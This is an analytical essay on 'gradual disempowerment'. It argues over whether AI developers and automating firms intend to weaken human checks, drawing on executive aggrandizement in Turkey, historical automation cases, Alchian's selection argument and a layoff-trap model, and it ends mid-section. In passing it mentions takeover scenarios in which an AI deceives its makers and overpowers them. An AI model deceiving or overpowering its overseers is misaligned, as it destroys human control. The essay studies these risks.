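# Are AI developers and automating firms aggrandizers? Intent and competition in gradual disempowerment

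## Gradual disempowerment and executive aggrandizement

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human labour and judgement, without any AI system plotting to seize power. Researchers who worry about AI had mostly pictured faster scenarios, such as a terrorist with a new pathogen or a machine that deceives its makers and then overpowers them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the slower scenario most fully in January 2025, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They presented a conference version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

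People often describe gradual disempowerment as a process without a culprit. Critics reply that companies and governments choose to automate and to gather control. Some of them compare this with what political scientists call executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power one by one, often by legal means. A check here is any person, rule or dependence that can stop or correct a powerful actor, such as a court, an election or a strike.

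### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the large systems that people live inside, chiefly the economy, culture and the state. They call such a system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they think two things keep it aligned. One is explicit control, which people exercise when they vote, buy, boycott or strike. The other is the system's dependence on people. An economy needs workers and customers, and a government needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will turn up. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than explicit control, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.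 People can buy things mostly because someone pays them to work.

AI could remove the need for human labor. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated ones. If AI could do those too, people would have no other work to move to. Their explicit control over the economy would also weaken, because employers could replace strikers and consumers would have less to spend.

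A government that lives mainly on taxing wages has reason to want its citizens healthy, educated and in work, because their output pays for the police and the roads. If firms replace most of their staff with AI, wages shrink and the government taxes the profits of the AI-run firms instead. It then gets little revenue back from what it spends on schools. Citizens still vote, but the government loses little revenue if it restricts their liberties. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger even if the government pays everyone an income out of the AI profits, because people who used to fund the state would then depend on it, and the state would hold the leverage they once had.

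Their precedent is the "rentier state", a country whose government lives on rents such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. This evidence is only suggestive. Norway sells a lot of oil and gas, yet *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks it among the three most democratic countries in the world. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes wages, so a defender of the argument can say that its government never stopped depending on taxpayers.

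Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the systems would keep one another in line, as a state does when it regulates a market, because influence between systems can as easily be harmful as helpful. A rich industry, for example, can sway the legislature that could restrain it. In culture, ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, so a creed that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. Ideas that AI systems produce and pass among themselves would lack that limit.

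In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have no control over society's direction. In the harsher one, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford the basics. The argument depends on AI outcompeting people in almost every role. It links a series of plausible mechanisms but doesn't include an estimate of how strong each one is.

### Who acts in this argument

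Kulveit and colleagues say the risk exists "without any coordinated power-seeking". Their conclusion adds that the driver need not be "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs" and can simply be "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". This account doesn't require AIs to act deliberately, but people still make decisions in it. A manager cuts staff, a minister buys a system, or a company resists regulation for the sake of future profits.

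Kulveit and colleagues claim that the individual decision may not matter much, because decision-makers who resist the pressure will "eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is competitive selection, the process by which actors who adopt an advantageous practice grow and the others shrink or disappear. If selection is strong enough, it doesn't matter whether a given manager is greedy or reluctant. But its strength in any particular industry or ministry is an empirical question, and they argue for such selection without measuring it.

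The phrase "local incentives" also covers cases that most people would describe very differently. A ruler who automates the police because human officers might refuse an order is following a local incentive, and so is a firm that automates because it will otherwise go bankrupt.

Kulveit and colleagues set aside intent on the part of AIs, and at least one later work treats the humans' part as unintentional too. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classifies six kinds of catastrophe along seven dimensions, including intent. Chin labels biological and cyber attacks intentional, but labels gradual loss of control "Unintentional", illustrating it with the economic scenario from Kulveit and colleagues and attributing it to many interacting agents, no single one of which causes it. This is an agentless framing, meaning one that describes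 disempowerment as the product of incentives and feedback loops, without anyone intending it.

Whether a risk is labelled intentional matters in practice because Chin proposes different remedies for intentional and unintentional risks. Those for intentional risks include checking who the customers are and disrupting malicious users, while those for unintentional risks include better accountability and analysis of what went wrong. But Chin draws the distinction oddly. Loss of autonomy falls on the intentional side when it results from AI surveillance that helps an authoritarian government, which Chin treats as similar to a weapons attack, but it is unintentional when it results from AI displacing people's labour. Part of the problem is that the scheme has only two categories, roughly misuse and accident, and an employer who replaces a workforce knowing what will follow fits neither.

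### Executive aggrandizement

Scholars of democracy had a similar argument about causes and culprits. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) complained that political scientists had studied the economic and institutional correlates of democratic collapse more than "choices and choosers". Backsliding is the general term for the state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain a democracy. Classic military coups had become rarer since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement had become more common. In executive aggrandizement, elected executives "weaken checks on executive power one by one", more slowly than in a coup and without a change of leader. Its defining feature is that each change takes a legal form, through some sort of vote or the decree of a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

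Bermeo's main example is Turkey. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party won the 2002 election by a wide margin, and its majority passed more than five hundred laws in his first two years in office. In 2004 the government revised the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing any subject the authorities considered controversial. It later passed defamation laws and laws that made it easier to block websites and identify their users. Many news outlets belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts, so journalists had to choose between speaking freely and keeping their jobs. More than eighty lost their jobs during the Gezi Park protests of 2013.

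The courts came next. A 2010 referendum approved two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. Another gave parliament, instead of the courts, the power to decide which parties were legal. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that governs the judiciary and control the board that disciplines judges. Within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

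None of these steps looked like a coup, and some hit military and civilian elites whose own democratic record was poor, which makes resistance hard to organise. Drawing on sixteen cases, Haggard lists the small size of each abuse as one cause of backsliding, because small abuses divide and disorient the opposition. Gradual disempowerment would presumably be hard to resist for the same reason.

Bermeo describes aggrandizement as a rational and often defensive response to incentives. That account doesn't support distinguishing the two ideas by saying that aggrandizers choose while everybody else responds to incentives. The three elected presidents before Rafael Correa of Ecuador, another of Bermeo's examples, all lost office early because of protests, hostile media and the decisions of legislators and judges, so Correa had reason to fear the same institutions. Bermeo adds that a bad purpose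 is difficult to prove, since healthy democracies also change their election and media laws often. A dissertation by Wintergerst (2025) finds that aggrandizement can even arise unintentionally, out of fragile institutions or responses to a crisis, though it may become deliberate later.

The two differ more clearly in how checks on power weaken. Erdoğan's government attacked the courts and the press directly. In the tax example, nobody needs to attack the taxpayers' leverage, because it disappears once the treasury has another source of money. The outcomes also differ. Aggrandizement is a form of power concentration, so it ends with a few people holding power. Gradual disempowerment taken to its limit might leave no human holding power, though it could well pass through a stage in which a few do.

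The best-known figures on how often aggrandizement destroys a democracy come from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries on how democratic they are. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) used V-Dem data and found 96 episodes of substantial decline in democracies between 1900 and 2019. Of the 84 that had ended, only 19 (23%) stopped short of breakdown, so that the country stayed a democracy. V-Dem's policy brief *U-turns* (January 2025) similarly found that roughly 80% of episodes since 1900 ended in breakdown, as did 41 of the 49 episodes since 1994 with a known outcome.

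Those counts include military coups, such as Mali's in 2012, so they do not measure how often aggrandizement alone ends a democracy. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, gives a list closer to Bermeo's idea, and the rate is lower. Of its 24 backsliding democracies, twelve became electoral autocracies (regimes that hold elections without being democratic). Some of the survivors, such as Mexico and Botswana, were still in decline when the data ended in 2024. The United States also counts as a survivor, based on an episode that began in 2016. Nord and colleagues have since described its decline under President Trump's second term as the most rapid executive aggrandizement in modern history, though they judge its elections largely unaffected so far. Somewhere between half and four fifths of episodes seem to end in democratic breakdown, but the estimate cannot be much more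 precise because it depends on what counts as an episode.

According to V-Dem, about half of the democracies that broke down became democracies again soon afterwards, typically with the help of independent courts, clean elections, a united opposition or mass protest. With the possible exception of Bolivia, none has recovered from a decline that lasted more than a decade. Recovery may matter more for the comparison with AI than the rate of breakdown. Courts, elections and protests can turn a regime around partly because rulers still need judges, officials, soldiers and taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need.

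### Intended and foreseen effects

"Deliberate" has so far covered both effects that a person intends and effects that a person only foresees and accepts, and the two should be kept apart. For example, a man mows his lawn at eight on a Sunday morning because he wants short grass. He knows that the noise will wake the woman next door, and he is a little sorry about it. The man on her other side mows at the same hour because they have quarrelled over a fence and he wants to wake her. The noise affects her in the same way in both cases, but only the second man intends to wake her.

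One way to tell them apart is by what each would do if he learned she was away for the weekend. The first man would mow anyway and the second would go back to bed.

The same test works on an employer who replaces warehouse staff with robots. She may know that the union will lose its power to strike. If she would buy the robots even if there were no union, the union's weakness is a foreseen effect of saving money. If she would not, weakening the union was her aim. Real motives are often mixed, and an employer who wants to weaken the union has every reason to claim that she only wants to save money. Harm that is foreseen but not intended is still blameworthy. A man who mows at four in the morning is at fault even if he only wants short grass, but unlike the neighbour with the grudge, he would probably accept a quiet mower.

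Since motives are hard to see, it helps to ask two counterfactual questions about any case. Would another person in the same post have acted differently and kept the post? If not, the person had no discretion (room to choose otherwise and keep the post), and a kinder replacement would change little. Would the same person have acted this way without rivals? If so, competitive pressure (the effect of expected losses to rivals on a decision-maker's choices) is a poor explanation of the act.

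An aggrandizer deliberately increases its own power by weakening the constraints on it. Erdoğan's treatment of the courts fits that description well, even allowing for the incentives he faced. Does the description also fit what companies and governments are doing with AI?

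## The objection that people are choosing this

When critics of the agentless framing object that people are choosing this, they can mean three things. The weakest claim is that identifiable people decide to automate. A stronger claim is that those people foresee that others will lose influence and go ahead anyway. The strongest is that they automate in order to gain control and remove whatever could stop them. It is easy to present evidence for the weakest claim as proof of the strongest.

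### Deciding, foreseeing and aiming

Kulveit and colleagues already accept that people decide to automate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) accepts this too, and restates their argument for a world where AI can do almost any mental work. In its account, outrage over selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the AI's decisions, and eventually nobody can take those decisions back. According to the paper, these mechanisms "require no malice". An official who hands decisions to a machine because it is cheaper is making a choice without malice, so the fact that people choose to automate doesn't refute the argument.

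Developers are more to blame for a harm if they foresaw it. Matthew Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026) quotes several heads of AI companies without naming them. One said that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop". Another said that the balance of power in a democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value", and that things become scary without it. This second statement is close to what Kulveit and colleagues argue, and it comes from someone building the technology. Butterick isn't neutral, since he represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI companies. Nor are the executives, whose companies' valuations depend on investors believing that AI will replace labour. But an executive who has publicly predicted these effects can't easily claim later that nobody foresaw them.

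Firms that buy AI foresee less than the developers that sell it. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI knows that those people will lose their jobs, but it has little reason to think that its own purchase will change how much the government needs taxpayers, because that depends on what thousands of other employers do. A developer that sells to all of those employers can better see their combined effect.

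Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes a factory owner who automated to gain control. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II added pneumatic moulding machines to the foundry at his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled workers could run them, but the castings were worse and cost more than before. McCormick was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders, and he saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organised the local union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time they had destroyed the union.

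The union was a check on McCormick, and he paid to remove it. Rulers have done similar things through construction. At Louis Napoleon's direction, Baron Haussmann built broad streets through Paris so that the street fighting of 1848 could not happen again. Only acting in order to remove a check makes someone an aggrandizer in the full sense, so foreseeing that workers will lose their leverage is not enough.

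Winner's other main example, the tomato harvester, looks quite different. Researchers at the University of California began developing the machine in the late 1940s to harvest tomatoes in a single pass. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it, and it saved them about five to seven dollars a ton. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the episode, concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

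Winner thinks that such cases don't fit the categories of intended and unintended at all, because public agricultural research had favoured big farms for decades and some people were bound to do better than others. That seems too quick, since someone decided year after year what the research should be for. People can also learn about a technology's effects while it is in use. Buses and buildings in the United States shut out many disabled people through neglect, and in the 1970s disabled people organised and pointed this out. After that, anyone who put up a building with steps and no ramp knew the effect. Farmworkers' lawyers did something similar when they sued the University of California over the harvester. Warnings that AI could erode human influence have been in print since early 2025 at the latest, so it is increasingly hard for developers to claim they didn't know.

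### Whether the technology leaves a choice

Winner distinguishes technologies that people can design in several ways, with different political results, from technologies that require a particular politics from whoever adopts them. His example of the second kind is the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command in any country that owns one, so the decision that matters is whether to have it. For flexible technologies, he argues, one has to look at who can influence which design is adopted.

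Butterick classes AI with the bomb as inherently political and thinks it will corrode democracy without any "malign actors". He illustrates this with the tomato harvester, but Winner lists the harvester among the flexible technologies. If AI were like the bomb, it would matter little who ran the companies once they had decided to build it. But if it is more like the harvester, the companies could have built versions that left people with more influence, and one can ask why they didn't.

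Butterick's own evidence suggests the harvester. He points out that AI companies could sell tools that help workers, but employers will pay more for tools that let them cut staff, who are among their largest expenses. So the companies have a choice, but helping workers earns them less. He also describes replacing labour as the industry's goal, which seems to conflict with his claim that the damage needs no bad actors. Both claims can be true if the goal is profit and the political damage is a side effect.

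### Would people put up with it?

Another version of the objection concerns the people who would lose out. Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He counters with an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. On this view, people choose both when they invent something and when they adopt it.

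The objection is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues can agree that people are making these choices. To answer them, a critic would have to show that competition puts little pressure on people to choose this way.

His complaint about feedback is better. He points out that in the gradual scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse and nothing counteracts the harm. He thinks this leaves out most of what happens when a technology threatens people's livelihoods. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and unions in the creative industries have struck and bargained over the use of AI. Many of the people now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did.

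Jedlička expects two blocs to form, one of people whose living depends on the AI industry and another of people it has shut out. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ. The upheaval might come before the technology does, if enough people believe that a machine surpassing them is coming. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

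Most of the actors he adds are opponents of automation, though he also describes an alliance of technology companies, financiers and government agencies with an interest in its growth. His critique therefore gives reason to doubt that a decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that anyone is aiming at one. His historical examples give only mixed support, since by his own account the machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact. Kulveit and colleagues also expect strikes to become less effective and automated security forces to contain a revolt.

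Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the people in charge, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether people would revolt while employers and governments still need them. Open conflict would at least make motives easier to judge, because a company that nobody opposes never has to show whether it would crush its opponents or reach an agreement with them.

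### Would the people at the top lose power too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everybody would. He thinks the convincing scenarios either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people want from it, or end with a few humans holding power. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI is aligned is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

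Davidson considers the economy, culture and the state in turn. Human wages may disappear, but if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, copying them is so cheap that competition should push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax away more than half of what AI systems earn. Wealth would become very concentrated, since only a small fraction of people own much capital, but it would still belong to humans. In culture, people with money would still decide what to pay for, and he expects others to copy those who visibly flourish rather than those harmed by AI-made content.

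Davidson's argument about the state bears most on intent. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, and he puts the number of people who control them in the dozens. If AI is aligned, those people will have truthful AI advisers that can warn them that they will lose their power if they stay on their present course. They are few enough to make a deal, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, each can punish a cheat later, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson can't see why Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would go on competing until they had lost everything.

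Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied in the comments. Kulveit thinks the argument survives even if AI systems do what their developers want and approve of. He doubts that formal power would remain real power, and gives the example of the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name although the King has almost no say over it. Property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A co-author adds that someone who loses their savings won't starve if they can still work, but might if they lived entirely on capital or a pension.

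Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up power peacefully with those examples in mind. That history fits the open conflict Jedlička expects better than it fits a gradual loss of power.

Davidson also thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit asks whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the republic is turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and the citizens to fight that. But a dictatorship is a form of power concentration, so this second case supports Davidson's side of the argument.

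Davidson makes the strongest case he can against his own position. In his scenario, there are about twenty leading companies and several rival blocs, so hundreds of executives, officials and owners would have to agree. Many of them have adopted ideologies that justify what they are already doing, and the rival states can't verify each other's AI systems without exposing their own secrets. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. A co-author of Kulveit's suggests that leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, taking a hundred years of wealth and power for themselves and letting their AI act freely afterwards. Much depends on how many people would have to agree and what each would lose by holding out, and the participants in the exchange are only guessing at both.

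Davidson adds that a few people could end up with all the power without having sought it. Elites may "allow market dynamics and competition and cultural evolution to play out" while everyone else loses influence. He distinguishes this from AI-enabled coups, in which people seize power outright. So if power ends up concentrated, that doesn't prove anyone aimed for it.

But his own argument makes it hard to call such an elite innocent. He assumes that leaders have honest advisers and could coordinate if they wanted to, so leaders who let the market run have foreseen what will happen to everyone else and accepted it. If they also block a tax or a law that would restore other people's influence, they are protecting their power from a check, which is much closer to what Erdoğan's government did.

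Davidson would leave most of this problem for later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. But Winner argues that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and that they lose it as money and habits build up around their choice. Citizens of backsliding democracies also had time to respond, and small abuses still divided them.

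### Why the greedy succeed

Defenders of the agentless framing reply to all of these critics that there are always greedy people, so it is more useful to ask why they succeed in one place and fail in another than to list them. That is a question about the system. Naming a ruthless chief executive achieves little if shareholders dismiss that person and promptly hire another ruthless one.

This is a good answer wherever the system would produce the same result no matter who was in charge. It works less well for aggrandizers, because they change the system. Turkey's next leader, whatever their character, will inherit the powers over judges that Erdoğan's government created. Someone who looks only at the Turkish courts as they are now will find a structural weakness and miss the people who caused it. Reforming a system also takes votes and signatures, so it helps to know who is withholding them.

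### Can a company intend anything?

McCormick's motive is easy to identify because he ran the firm and stated it. But most large companies act through boards, whose members may vote for the same thing for different reasons. Suppose three directors must decide whether to replace the warehouse staff with robots. They agree that the company should buy the robots if the robots will save money, or if ending strikes is alone worth the price.

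| Director | Will the robots save money? | Is ending strikes worth the price? | Buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cleo | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The board votes two to one to buy, although a majority rejects each reason for buying, so we can't tell from the vote whether the company was trying to save money or to break the union. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) discusses a case with the same structure, in which three judges must grant a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess.

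Now suppose that the chair has the directors vote on the two reasons and lets those votes decide the result. The company doesn't buy the robots, although two of its three directors wanted to. Partly because a group's position can differ from that of most of its members in this way, Christian List and Philip Pettit hold in *Group Agency* (2011) that corporate agents exist over and above the individuals who compose them, and that law and morality should take account of these agents. If they are right, a company that settles on its reasons and keeps acting on them can have an aim in a fairly ordinary sense.

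Directors can also vote strategically. Ben wants the union gone, but he knows that a court may read the minutes. So he votes that the robots will save money, though he doesn't believe it. His vote gives that reason a majority, the company buys the robots, and the minutes record a cost-saving measure. Anyone who treated the company as a single mind and relied on its official reasons would get the motive wrong.

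The company's actions over several years are better evidence of its intent than what it wrote down. It might keep the robots even after they turn out to lose money, as McCormick kept his moulding machines. Or, if a court stops it from replacing the staff, it might move the warehouse to a town where the union has no members. A company that keeps changing its methods but always targets the union has shown that it aims to weaken the union.

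In one of his replies to Davidson, Kulveit says that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large corporation is often more its servant than its master. If states and corporations are themselves agents, then a process in which they grow at the expense of everybody, including their own leaders, does have agents, though none of them is a person. Deciding whether a particular ministry or firm has aims of its own, or only habits that nobody has bothered to change, would still require the kind of evidence just described.

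### When a firm is an aggrandizer

Taken together, the cases of Erdoğan and McCormick suggest five conditions for calling a firm an aggrandizer.

- It can decide. California's tomato industry lost more than three thousand growers, but an industry has no board and can't decide anything.
- It had alternatives that it could have survived. A small grower who had to buy a harvester or go bankrupt had none.
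- It aimed at power. The engineers who developed the harvester, as far as anyone has shown, did not.
- It weakened a check on itself. A firm that grows because it makes a better machine may become powerful while unions, courts and regulators stay as strong as they were.
- Each step made the next one easier. A leader who has gained the power to appoint judges has less to fear from the courts when the next law comes up. This is what separates aggrandizement from a single blow such as a coup.

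McCormick meets the first four conditions. He had alternatives, since he ran a process that lost money for three years and stayed in business. Winner's account ends with the destruction of the union and doesn't discuss whether this made further moves against the workers easier. So on the evidence Winner gives, even this very clear case of automating for control doesn't meet all five conditions. A firm can do serious harm without meeting them all, but "reckless" or "ruthless" is then probably the right word for it.

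Alternatives and aims are the hardest of these to observe, and the two counterfactual questions are meant to help with them. The first is whether another owner in McCormick's place would have acted differently and kept the factory. Another owner very likely would have, since bargaining with the moulders would have been cheaper. The second is whether McCormick would have bought the machines if he had had no rivals. He probably would have, because the machines raised his costs and rivals only make high costs harder to bear, so competition is a poor explanation of what he did.

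For the tomato growers, the answers depend on when they bought a harvester. The first buyers could have kept picking by hand for a while, but once most of their neighbours had gone under, anyone who wanted to stay in business had little choice. Even a grower with no rivals, though, would have liked to save five dollars a ton. Someone who would act the same way without competitors may want power or may just want money, and we can't tell which by asking about rivals. We have to ask whether they would still have made the purchase if there had been no check to weaken.

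Butterick reports that early in 2026, a technology company's chief executive laid off 40% of the staff, citing AI, and the share price rose by nearly 25%. An executive who refused to do this would have passed up a large reward, but would not necessarily have lost the job. If the shareholders would have replaced anyone who refused, then the choice was theirs, and we can ask what they would have lost by refusing. We would fail to find anyone with a choice only if everyone up the chain would lose the business by refusing, because a rival would take the customers.

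## How competition can drive automation that nobody wants

Competition can produce automation that nobody wants in two ways. The first is competitive selection, in which firms that keep their workers shrink or close, whatever anyone intended. In the second, managers understand that automation will hurt all of them, but each automates anyway because holding back alone would cost money and prevent little of the damage. People call both "competition", but the two need different evidence and leave managers with different amounts of choice.

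### Survival without motives

Alchian (1950) gave the classic account of economic selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He asked how economists could predict anything about firms when nobody, including the firms, can tell in advance which decisions will be profitable. He argued that economists can often ignore what managers are thinking, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, regardless of how the survivors made their profit.

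He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so eventually everyone still driving is on that road. An onlooker might think they chose wisely, although they were only lucky.

Another of his examples is closer to automation. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce in response. The firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs, so they are more likely to survive. The average firm therefore ends up using less labour, even though no manager decided to replace workers.

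Faster growth can give automated firms most of an industry's output, whatever anyone's motives are. Suppose two groups of firms each produce half of the output. One group has replaced most of its staff with AI and grows by 10% a year, while the other has kept its staff and grows by 5%. The automated group has 61% of output after ten years, 72% after twenty and 91% after fifty.

The speed depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If the automated group grew by 20% a year, it would reach 91% in about seventeen years. At 50% a year it would take six and a half years, and at 7% more than 120. Without an estimate of the gap, the "eventually" in Kulveit and colleagues' argument could mean less than a decade or more than a century.

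"Displaced" is also ambiguous. After fifty years the slower group produces only 9% of the industry's output, but that is more than eleven times what it produced at the start, and its managers may never have been in danger of losing their jobs. If the industry had not grown, the same loss of share would have cut the group's output by more than four fifths, and many of its firms would have closed. So selection can greatly reduce the share of the economy that depends on human workers without forcing any manager to automate.

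Selection also can't spread a practice until some firm tries it. Alchian separates the chance that anyone tries a practice from the chance that it then survives. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, however poorly they all perform. If every insurer keeps its claims staff, none of them loses business by doing so. The first insurer to automate therefore isn't responding to an automated rival, though it may fear that one is coming. Its reasons matter more than those of the firms that follow.

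The followers may copy the leaders before competition drives them out. Alchian expects managers to copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, because they can't tell which of those traits caused the success. Imitation can spread automation much faster than differences in growth would, and it can also spread unprofitable automation, at least for a while.

Alchian's argument requires only that surviving firms make some profit. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of his idea, reports that mainstream economists nonetheless came to value his article as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. A company with a patent or loyal customers can keep an expensive workforce for years if its owners will accept a lower return. Selection also favours automation only where it cuts costs or raises sales, so any foundry that copied McCormick's moulding machines would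 have been at a disadvantage.

### Perry's ships

Jedlička compares technology to a door that people can decide whether to walk through. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe agreed that technology only opens the door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group uses a technology in a way that gives it an advantage, other groups eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to the group that did.

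Dafoe had set out this theory, which he called military-economic adaptationism, as an academic in 2015. At the time of the interview he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Working for an AI developer gave him an interest in believing that competition leaves little choice, but he held the view long before he worked there.

He describes selection at several levels. What two people build in a workshop depends mostly on their own ideas. If they want their invention to spread, they need money and have to compete for it. A society with a particular way of life also needs resources, and it may eventually have to defend them against a neighbour.

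His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled for roughly 250 years and, in Dafoe's telling, deliberately gave up firearms, keeping them under central control until people had largely forgotten how to make them. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to open the country to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and said he would return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

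Japan's rulers had made a real choice about technology, and it lasted for two centuries. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that the sea made this possible, since a country on the steppes of Asia would have had to worry about invasion much sooner. After 1853, probably no shogun could have kept the old policy and stayed in office.

But a foreign threat doesn't determine how a country responds. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Japan succeeded in modernising its state while Qing China failed. China had lost a war to Britain by 1842, more than a decade before Perry reached Japan. Foreign pressure made staying the same harmful, but China's rulers accepted that harm for seventy years, until the Qing dynasty ended in 1912.

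Dafoe's theory therefore applies better in some conditions than in others, depending mostly on the scale of study. He notes that scholars who study technology up close, through meetings and letters, tend to conclude that people chose it, while those who study centuries tend to conclude that people had little choice. He compares the close observers to scientists who know that wind and thrown stones make waves, and who dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water level follows the moon. Both explanations can be right. For example, the minutes of a single firm might show that its board freely chose to cut staff, while fifty years of data might show that firms with large staffs disappeared.

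The intensity of competition matters too. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. Wiblin doubts that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, plans its housing or cities out of fear of invasion. Dafoe replies that warnings about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics.

That reply depends on an idea Dafoe calls vicarious selection. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to find its flaws without crashing real planes. Similarly, managers can imagine what would happen to a firm that didn't automate, and automate before it happens to theirs. This would explain why firms adopt a technology even when few of their rivals have failed. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because a manager who automates out of an accurate fear of rivals looks the same as one who automates because other managers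 say it is inevitable. Dafoe concedes that one could equally say that an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness is driving people. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to look at what happened to firms that didn't automate.

### The AI layoff trap

Alchian's argument works even if managers understand nothing. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) instead assume that every firm foresees exactly what will happen. Workers are also customers, so if firms lay them off and they don't find equally good work, they spend less, and every firm in the market loses sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask why firms that foresee this don't stop.

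In the model, N identical firms start with people doing every task, and each firm chooses what fraction to hand over to AI. Automating a task saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes *ℓ* from total spending in the market, because the person who did the task has less to spend. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a fraction *α* of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs *kα*, so *k* measures the friction.

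For example, suppose the wage is 1 and AI can do the same task for 0.3, so *s* is 0.7. Suppose also that workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, and that someone who loses a job recovers 30% of the lost income through new work or benefits. Each automated task then reduces spending on these firms' products by half of the remaining 0.7, so *ℓ* is 0.35. Let *k* be 1.

The firms share the market equally, so a firm that automates a task loses only *ℓ*/N of its own sales, and its rivals lose the rest. It goes on automating until the next task would cost as much to integrate as it would gain, which happens at

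α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of spending and stop sooner, at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

The formulas give the following results with the numbers above. The last two columns use the paper's equations for profit and workers' income, with profit measured against a market in which nobody automates.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Change in profit, as a share of the original wage bill | Workers' income, as a share of the original |
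|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +6.1% | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | +4.6% | 63% |
| 10 | 66.5% | +1.2% | 53% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51% |

A monopolist bears the whole loss when the workers it replaces spend less, so it is in its interest to stop automating at 35% of tasks. Ten firms automate nearly twice as much and keep only about a fifth of the extra profit they could have had. If there are very many firms, they automate 70% of tasks, workers lose half their income, and owners earn exactly what they did before AI arrived.

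Talking it over wouldn't help the firms, because each firm's best choice depends on its own savings and its own share of the lost sales, not on its rivals' decisions. In a market of ten firms, each earns the most by automating 66.5% of its tasks, whatever the others promise or do.

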